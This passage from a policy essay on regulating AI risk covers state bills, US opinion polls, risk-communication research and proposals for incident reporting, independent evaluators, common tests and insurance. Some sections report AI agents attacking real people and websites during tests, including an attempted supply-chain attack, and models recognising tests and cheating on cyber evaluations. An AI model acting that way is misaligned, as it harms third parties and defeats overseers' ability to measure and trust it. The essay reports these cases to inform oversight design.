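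The bill thus comes closer than any of the other texts to requiring a risk number, though it does not supply one or require anyone to write one down. It also sets no ceiling on the risk. If the same model brought $200 billion in benefits, the test would tolerate a 20 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. British nuclear regulators, by contrast, set a ceiling on the risk of death, however much electricity the plant produces. The bill's formula also adds the benefits and the risk together, even though they may fall on different people.

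Under the bill, licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers. Each organisation applying for a licence would propose its own tests and metrics, and an official in the Commerce Department could license it only after finding every part of its plan adequate. The department would also write minimum requirements for company frameworks, after publishing a draft and inviting comments. Companies and their critics could challenge its reasons in court, as they did with the rules on lead and benzene. Anthropic's draft would not let the department set standards, so Congress would have to pass a new law whenever the tests became outdated.

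### Who could accept the reasons?

The state laws have a fairly secure legal basis. The legislatures wrote the duties into the statutes themselves, and none of the three laws requires a finding of significant risk before those duties apply, so a company could not use the argument that defeated OSHA's benzene limit. A company might still argue that a state is forcing it to speak, and Congress could override the laws, as both federal proposals would, but measuring the risk would not solve either problem.

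The lack of an agreed risk number would cause more trouble when a state tried to enforce its law. An attorney general who accused a company of hiding a catastrophic risk would have to show that the risk was "material". The company could call an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, and argue that its statements were reasonable and made in good faith. It would be much simpler to prove that a company had skipped a test it promised in its framework, because the state wouldn't have to estimate any risk.

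The laws are also easy to justify to the companies that bear the cost. Complying costs little compared with training a model, and the California legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Even someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely could accept a requirement to publish a safety plan and follow it.

People who bear the risk have less reason to be satisfied. In an official analysis, the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and describes transparency as its means of ensuring safety. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, a supporter of SB 315 says the bill replaces "blind trust with verifiable disclosure". That is a fair description of what the audit would add. Residents learn from disclosure how a company judged the risk, but no public body has to decide whether they should be exposed to it. If a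 company reported a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and had followed its own framework, SB 53 would give California no power to stop the release.

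## Does the public want numbers before it accepts AI regulation?

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI, and they reached that view without an agreed estimate of the danger. Opinion surveys are the most direct evidence of public acceptance, but they mostly measure whether people want rules in general, and it is harder to find out whether people would put up with a particular rule.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives the Pew Research Center's latest figures. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the summer, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers late September.

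| Survey of US adults | Dates in 2026 and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September, 2,140 people | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64 percent too fast |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 17–23 February, 5,119 people | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 67 percent little or none |
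| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July, 1,320 people | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68 percent too little |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September, 1,202 people | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86 percent yes |

If the Pew and Annenberg figures describe the same population, at least 35 percent of adults both think the government has done too little and doubt that it can do the job well (68 + 67 − 100).

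These opinions seem fairly settled. In February, 63 percent told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same share as AP-NORC found in September. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer, and the share who said "too little" rose from 65 to 68 percent, which could be chance. But few people consider AI a top priority. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21 percent put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. That was three times the share in December 2025, but 61 percent chose inflation.

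People in other countries also want rules, and many trust their governments more than Americans do. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70 percent thought AI regulation was necessary. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States. Trust in government looks lower in Britain, as it does in the United States. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, 89 percent wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and 84 percent feared that the government would put the technology industry's interests first.

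Support for a policy in a poll depends a great deal on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, a weaker sample than a random one. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21 percent chose the ban. The survey also found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the question did not specify how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost.

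Wording also matters for a statistic that campaigners often cite. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. American surveys show little sign of such a drop. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Differently worded questions can also produce a gap as large as Seismic's within a single poll. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own than about people using AI to do harm. Unless Seismic asked comparable people the same question both times, its figures are weak evidence that concern fell.

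### A rule with a price

Several surveys do mention a downside, but it is nearly always slower AI development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred speed. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast would not count slower development as a downside. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

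Falling behind China is a more convincing downside, since 69 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead. When Fox News asked voters to choose, about eight in ten preferred careful development to a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. So most people still prefer caution when it has at least one downside that people say they care about.

None of these surveys stated what a safety rule would cost the respondent's household. The closest evidence is a Politico poll about data centres, which house the computers that run AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 37 percent of respondents supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent at $50. The comparison is loose because a data centre may do little for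 its neighbours, whereas a safety rule is supposed to protect them.

Climate policy is a closer parallel, and climate change is measured far better than AI risk. In 2018 AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked Americans whether they would pay a monthly fee to fight climate change. At $1 a month, 57 percent said yes, but at $40 only 23 percent did. Decades of temperature records and agreed models had not made most people willing to pay much.

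The sums at stake in AI regulation may be smaller. The United States has about 130 million households, so a safety measure that costs $2 billion a year comes to about $15 per household, or $1.30 a month. Companies would pay first, and most people would never see a bill. They might notice other effects more, such as delays to new medicines. Half of Navigator Research's respondents named health and science as one of the two things about AI that gave them most hope. Asking whether they would accept a rule that delayed a new cancer drug by a year would test their support much harder than the usual survey question. American drivers in 1973 presumably favoured road safety too, but many objected when a safety device kept their cars from starting.

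### Whom people want to do the measuring

Porter's history describes officials who turned to numbers because nobody trusted them. It suggests that Americans' distrust over AI should be leading them to ask for numbers now. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and in an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

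Most people want independent experts to test AI systems before release. In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted this, 48 percent wanted the government to do the testing and 37 percent wanted each company to do it. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48 percent, ahead of a new federal agency similar to the FDA with 33 percent and AI companies with 21 percent. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89 percent of 1,690 adults would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

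The public agrees less on who should regulate AI than these majorities suggest. According to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, more than twice the share that picked a new agency from Navigator Research's list. Voters in the Fox News poll were split among the technology industry (28 percent), state governments (26 percent) and Congress (24 percent). When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, a third of adults were not sure.

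Public opinion is clearer on whether companies should regulate themselves. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump announced a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would accept outside safety assessments and tighten their internal controls. In Verasight's survey, 43 percent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

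So people do want measurement, in the sense of tests by someone other than the developer. None of these surveys asked whether respondents also wanted an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, or how low that probability would have to be. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the campaign group Demand Progress, comes closest. In it, 76 percent said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Taken literally, that requirement would keep every advanced model off the market, because current tests cannot rule out dangerous abilities. Many respondents probably meant only that somebody should test the systems properly first.

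### Do numbers make an agency more trusted?

Officials often fear losing the public's trust if they admit how uncertain an estimate is. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with five experiments on 5,780 people. Participants read a fact about a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true figure might be higher or lower. One experiment ran on the BBC News website.

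People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Readers seem to take a range as a sign that somebody has worked out the limits of the error, which they would have to guess from a vague warning. On this evidence, an agency that has a range should publish it.

Risk estimates may be harder to communicate than unemployment figures. In 1995 Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic gave people in Eugene, Oregon, invented news stories that described a pollution risk with either a single estimate or a range. Some readers thought the range showed that the agency was honest, and others thought it showed incompetence. People also found a risk of one in a million less believable than a risk of one in 1,000. They might therefore be less likely to believe an agency's estimate of AI risk if the estimate is low.

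Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans in 2020, on forecasts of deaths from Covid-19. Playing down the forecasts' uncertainty could raise support for science-based policies in the short run. But the gain shrank when the forecasts had to change, and trust in science could even fall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a similar experience in 1979, when it disowned the summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

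Trusting a number is also different from supporting the policy it is meant to justify. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), John Kerr and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Readers judged the balanced message more trustworthy, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. A regulator that published a frank estimate of AI risk might therefore gain trust but win less support for its rule than if it had tried to persuade.

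All these experiments used quantities that somebody had measured or could soon check. The ranges were narrow compared with those for AI, where estimates of the chance of catastrophe can differ by a factor of 100 or more. An official who announced a risk of "between 0.1 and 10 percent" might seem candid or might alarm people, and the experiments don't show which is more likely.

### Hazard and outrage

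The risk-communication expert Peter Sandman thinks that officials and the public often talk past each other because they mean different things by "risk". In a passage that *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* quotes, he calls the experts' quantity, magnitude multiplied by probability, the *hazard*. The public responds to something he calls *outrage*. His formula is

risk = hazard + outrage

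Sandman argues that people judge a risk partly by the circumstances in which they face it. They feel more outrage when somebody else imposes the risk, when the danger is unfamiliar or dreaded, when one group gains while another is exposed, and when those in charge will not listen. Advanced AI has most of these features. Outrage has no unit, so nobody can add it to expected deaths, but a regulator who lowers only the hazard may find people as angry as before.

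Slovic and colleagues had found something similar in the late 1970s, when they asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a panel of experts put it twentieth. Yet both lay groups also gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. They feared a disaster, and their own low estimate for an ordinary year didn't reassure them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals addressed the hazard but little of the outrage.

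The consumer advocate Ralph Nader went further than Sandman and distrusted risk assessment as a whole, calling it "massive overcomplication and overabstraction" in remarks that the same essay quotes. On this view, a dispute over who may expose whom to danger is political, and risk assessment moves it into a technical setting where companies have most of the experts. Any estimate can be refined, so there is always a reason to delay action, even when the people affected can already see the harm.

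Nader's warning has some force against demanding that AI regulators estimate the probability of catastrophe before they act, because nobody knows how to estimate it reliably. It is a weaker argument against estimates in general, because the residents who sued over ethylene oxide relied on an estimate.

The usual reply to Sandman is that outrage can pull effort away from larger hazards. In 1987 about 75 managers and specialists at the EPA compared 31 environmental problems in a report called *Unfinished Business*. They found that the agency's priorities matched public concern more closely than the staff's own view of the risks. The specialists ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer, as a high risk, but it got little attention, while old chemical waste dumps got a great deal despite ranking lower. The specialists relied largely on judgement because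 the data were too patchy for a proper calculation, but few people now doubt they were right about radon.

Something similar may be happening with AI. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of adults who told Annenberg they opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while opinion on regulation hardly moved. Higher electricity bills are a real grievance, but a law to lower them would not make it harder to build a pathogen. The British research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, human extinction scored lowest, at 14. Legislators who followed public anger would probably address catastrophic risk last.

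Outrage can be well informed, though. In the forever-chemicals essay, Bogen points out that there is already substantial evidence for many harms of the kind caused by discriminatory hiring software and AI companions aimed at children. But neither a low score for extinction nor the 73 percent in the Quinnipiac poll shows how large the hazard is. People know best what they will accept, but most have no special knowledge of whether an AI system could escape control.

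### Being heard

People might accept a rule made through a fair procedure even when a number would not persuade them. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter fixed the target, some could do so only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

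People can judge a procedure fair without accepting its result. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues studied this in a large series of experiments, reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). Fair procedures made people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but getting the decision they wanted mattered far more. If a rule delays a developer's product, a public hearing may make the developer feel better treated without making it accept the rule.

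Openness has mixed effects as well. In a 2014 experiment, the Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht found that it did less for public acceptance in areas where officials must trade human life and well-being against other things. Many people dislike seeing such a trade made at all. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, found that mock jurors punished a car company more severely if it had carefully weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A regulator who published an acceptable probability of an AI catastrophe would be making this kind of trade in public. Publishing it may still be right, because people are entitled to know about the trade, but the regulator could well lose some support.

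During the international AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel of 11 randomly selected members of the public, who spent four days listening to experts and questioning them. Their recommendations mostly concerned who should decide. They included a global governing body for AI in which citizens would sit alongside scientists, companies and governments, and a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions. Eleven people cannot represent a country, but like the citizens' board that reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, they reached conclusions without first settling how large the risk was.

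Such a panel can help a government only if people outside the panel also accept its result, and that depends on how politicians respond. In a 2023 survey experiment, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere found that a citizens' panel could raise the wider public's support for the political system when politicians adopted its recommendations. When politicians ignored the recommendations, support could end up lower than if there had been no panel.

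## What measurement system would AI regulation need?

Most people in the polls wanted somebody other than the developer to test AI models. A regulator would also need to know how often models misbehave in ordinary use, how much damage that causes, and whether a second laboratory would get the same test result. On 18 November 2026, politicians in California and Britain published plans that would meet some of these needs. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report to the House of Commons, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, beginning with the lack of any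 definition of acceptable risk.

A full system would have roughly these parts:

| Part | What it would measure | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What goes wrong in real use, and how often | A body with no power to punish |
| Independent evaluation | Whether developers' safety claims are true | Evaluators whom the developer does not choose |
| Common test methods | Whether different laboratories get the same result | National institutes and standards bodies |
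| Scientific assessment | What researchers agree on, and how strong the evidence is | An international panel |
| Limit on risk | Nothing, since it is a choice about how much harm to accept | A legislature |
| Insurance | How likely a loss seems to somebody who would have to pay for it | Private insurers, or one that the companies own jointly |

### Near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

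The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over. Pilots, controllers and mechanics write to NASA about mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove the names, alert the FAA to anything urgent and add the report to a public database. If the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, it waives the penalty for anyone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

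AI has no equivalent. California and the EU require companies to report some serious incidents, but the Commons committee found no such duty in Britain. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news stories, which rarely cover events that nearly caused harm.

The closest equivalent to a pilot reporting their own mistake came from a government body, the AI Security Institute. It published a report on its own failure after its AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test. *Updates on AISI's work* describes its later study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install). The institute also called its incident "one of several across the sector". Any laboratory that gives agents similar internet access can learn from the report, as TWA's pilots could have learned from United's.

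The Commons committee considers it a weakness that the institute is not a regulator, but this would help it collect confidential reports, for the same reason that pilots preferred to report to NASA. However, the institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so it might hesitate to publish a pattern of reports that embarrassed one of them. A law requiring it to publish would help.

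Companies also have more reason than pilots to keep quiet. A pilot who reports a hazard may be protecting their own life, whereas a company may be creating evidence for a lawsuit. In the week of Newsom's announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's agents (*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, CalMatters, republished by Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). One solution is to bar the state from using a confidential report against the company, but still let it sue with evidence it found elsewhere.

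The experts who advised Newsom focused on serious incidents. They would cut the deadline for reporting them from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Both changes seem useful, but a 48-hour deadline backed by penalties is unlikely to prompt reports of the minor, embarrassing mistakes that make up most of NASA's collection.

### Incidents per hour of use

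A count of incidents can mislead even if every report is accurate. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = U × λ × d

where U is the amount of use, λ the number of incidents per unit of use and d the share of incidents that somebody reports. Only λ describes how safe the model is. Suppose two invented companies sell AI agents and measure use in agent-hours, with one agent working for one hour counting as one.

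| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 10 |
| Agent-hours | 200 million | 5 million |
| Reports per million agent-hours | 0.2 | 2 |
| Share of incidents reported | 5 percent | 50 percent |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 4 | 4 |

Company A and Company B have equally safe agents, but B's staff report incidents more honestly. A looks four times as dangerous as B by the number of reports, and B looks ten times as dangerous as A by their rate. If a regulator punished B for its higher rate, companies would learn to report less.

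Aviation authorities know how many hours aircraft fly, so they can calculate accident rates. They cannot calculate a rate for near misses, and NASA warns that its voluntary reports do not show how common a problem is. AI developers could do better, because they can keep records of what their agents do. An outside reviewer could count the incidents in a random sample of those records, so the estimated rate would not depend on voluntary reports. Privacy is an obstacle because the records contain customers' work, but the reviewer could examine them on the company's premises or use software that shows only the suspicious parts.

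A regulator would also want separate figures for agent-hours with different permissions, because an hour spent summarising documents does not expose anyone to the same danger as an hour with an administrator's password. The AI Security Institute has begun this work by analysing 177,000 tools that AI agents use, but companies have no general duty to disclose agent-hours. California's experts recommended one disclosure of this kind, that developers report how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would not measure harm by itself, but officials could use it to track how fast exposure to one of the least understood dangers is growing.

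### Evaluators who want to be invited back

Incident reports arrive after release, so a regulator also needs someone to check a developer's claims beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Limited access is one reason. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the longest access one developer gave any outside evaluator before a release was between two and three weeks. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that Britain's institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and they write that its access has been under threat.

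After AI agents attacked business and government websites during tests in 2026, the heads of leading AI companies committed to evaluations by independent auditors. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access does not guarantee useful evidence. An evaluator could spend a month inside a company and learn only that an early version of a model refused 500 requests the company had suggested. To produce evidence, the evaluator has to choose the tests, examine the version customers will get and be free to publish a bad result. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models itself, also wants "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, to deal with models that recognise when they are being tested.

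Evaluators also depend on the companies for contracts. In another CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost carried in 2026, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her they have to be careful with their clients "because we want them to let us back in". Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. METR produces some of the most widely used figures on AI ability, so this problem affects the better evaluators too.

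Pollution control offers unusually good evidence on how to reduce such pressure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

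The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they are easier to make at a chimney than on an AI model. But California could copy most of the design. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for evaluators and create a public registry of them. *AB 1405*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the registry bill, describes rules against conflicts of interest and records opposition from industry associations. Newsom's experts want the state to license evaluators, revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill, and consider assigning evaluators to companies. Assignment matters most, because a licensed evaluator who depends on a client's goodwill is still under pressure to please the client.

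Competent evaluators may be harder to find than independent ones. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many existing methods work poorly for agents, because agents act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. If few evaluators know how to test agents, a state that excludes everyone with ties to a developer may have almost nobody left to hire.

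### A common way of testing

If two laboratories disagree about how much benzene is in the air, they can both measure a sample of known concentration to find out which is wrong. AI evaluators have no such sample, but they can at least run the same test on the same model. A common method would have to fix the computing budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the treatment of a model that cheats. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls such settings "part of what is being measured". The AI Security Institute, for example, found that letting agents use more computing power changed how capable they appeared, which tasks they could solve and how fast AI seemed to be improving. It also found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability.

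Several public bodies are working on this. In October 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute began a programme to develop best practice with companies, which could later become formal standards. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not want to impose requirements. Earlier that year the institute and its American partner, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

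Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). None of this work binds developers, and China is not a member. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues observe in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) that without common methods, evaluators have to design a new test for each case, which rarely scales.

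A standard test also gives developers a target. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, apply Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They think AI makes the problem worse, partly because models can detect when they are being tested and even work out the test's purpose.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise the standard laboratory test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. American researchers discovered this by driving cars fitted with portable instruments, and the EU later added a road test to its laboratory one. The equivalent for AI is to compare test results with the incident rate in real use. If a model does well on the test but has a high incident rate in use, the test has stopped working. Keeping some of the tasks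 secret and replacing them regularly would also help, though it would make the test harder for outsiders to check.

Developers can also influence a standard before it exists. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) write that the companies that build and sell AI play a key role in designing its evaluations, and that people use the same evaluations for marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a company paper from December, calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also asks governments to build on industry's existing practices and involve its experts from the start. That is reasonable, since companies have much of the expertise and Microsoft would leave authority over the requirements with governments. But a developer can propose a test that its own models happen to pass. Governments can limit this by publishing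 draft methods with their reasons and paying independent researchers to look for flaws in them.

### A scientific panel

Someone has to combine thousands of test results and incident reports into an overall assessment of the science. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that rapid technical change has prevented a stable scientific consensus.

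For climate change, this is the job of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments created in 1988. Hundreds of scientists review published studies for the panel, which does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line. The process takes years, but governments find it hard to dismiss a sentence they have already approved. The panel also gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent, which avoids the confusion among the NATO officers. The scientists also state how much confidence they have in a finding, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Lohn's advice to ask about the evidence as well as the probability has much the same purpose.

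AI has two counterparts. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and Britain's institute coordinates it. Its experts control the text, so they can publish quickly and bluntly, but governments can more easily ignore findings whose wording they did not negotiate. The United Nations General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and produce a yearly summary without recommending policies. Even a yearly report may be too slow if the time horizons METR measures keep growing tenfold in a year.

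Both bodies also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Climate scientists can use data from thermometers and satellites that no oil company owns. But an AI panel needs developers' records to learn how often agents exceed their instructions, and no panel has a right to see them. A sound incident system would therefore do more for scientific assessment than a larger panel.

### One failure in a billion hours

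The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to hear from researchers and then decide how much risk is acceptable.

Aviation's famous limit, which Koessler and colleagues cite, shows how such a decision can look like a calculation. Under FAA rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators reached this figure in three steps. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them:

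1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The first two numbers came from experience, but the regulators themselves called the assumption of 100 failures arbitrary. Their underlying judgement was that a new aircraft should be no more dangerous than existing ones, which passengers had been willing to board.

No aircraft type has flown close to the three billion hours needed to confirm the limit, so manufacturers use analysis to show that their aircraft meet it. This analysis can be wrong. Boeing, for example, did not class a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would correct the problem within seconds. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, showed that this assumption was wrong.

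An AI regulator could not repeat any of the three steps, because there are no past catastrophes to count and no complete list of the ways a general-purpose model can fail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, discussed the comparison at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris with experts from aviation, nuclear power and AI. In its account, which has the heading "Beware the analogy", the OECD also warns that a numerical limit can hide the value judgements behind it.

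Some participants objected that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing limits there, which is a fair point about when to start. But nuclear engineers could estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals only in 1986, almost three decades after the first American nuclear power plant opened. AI regulators can borrow the reasoning behind those goals more easily than the number. They could ask, for example, that an AI agent with access to a hospital's records leak them no more often than the hospital's own staff do. This would work only for harms that people already cause at a known rate.

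### What would an insurer charge?

Insurance premiums could provide another estimate of the risk. If an insurer charges $20 million a year for $1 billion of cover, and half the premium covers expenses and profit, it expects to pay out $10 million a year, which implies a 1 percent annual chance of a full claim. Unlike most forecasters, the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. It can also inspect its customers and refuse to cover careless ones.

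But the price of insurance covers only the losses that the insurer must pay. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, a thousand times what the insurer expects to pay. The developer may not worry about the rest, because it could never pay a trillion dollars. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Insurance can even make a company less careful, since somebody else pays for its mistakes.

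*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance would reduce harm from AI only if the government designed the market carefully. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company did not fund the research. Trout proposes requiring the main developers to buy cover for catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably from a single specialised insurer that they own together. Each developer would then pay for the others' accidents and so have a reason to demand precautions. No developer could use an insurer that it alone owned.

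The jointly owned insurer seems a promising inspector, but it would still struggle to set a price. Nuclear power shows how insurers act when they have no accident record. In 1957 American insurers offered at most $60 million of cover for each reactor, less than 1 percent of the $7 billion that the government estimated for a worst-case accident in a study that year. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million. The insurers' refusal to offer more was informative, but no one could work out from it how likely a meltdown was. For common harms such as data breaches, where claims arrive every month, premiums could become a useful measure of risk within a few years.

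### Deadlines for better numbers

Building this measurement system would take years, and a company that dislikes a rule can keep asking for more studies. The EPA began to reassess the toxicity of dioxin, a by-product of burning waste, in 1991. It published the part on harms other than cancer in 2012 and never finished the part on cancer.

*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* concludes from experts' disagreement about AI that companies should stop any research that risks killing everyone until somebody understands the danger, and that a company that wants to continue should have to prove its research safe. This would end the delay, but in practice it would be a ban, and legislators should debate it as one. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim argues that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes. A regulator can avoid both by matching each rule to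 the evidence available and tightening the rule as the evidence improves.

Climate policy shows that governments can start to act on a risk while estimates of its size still vary widely. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992, although the IPCC still gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021.

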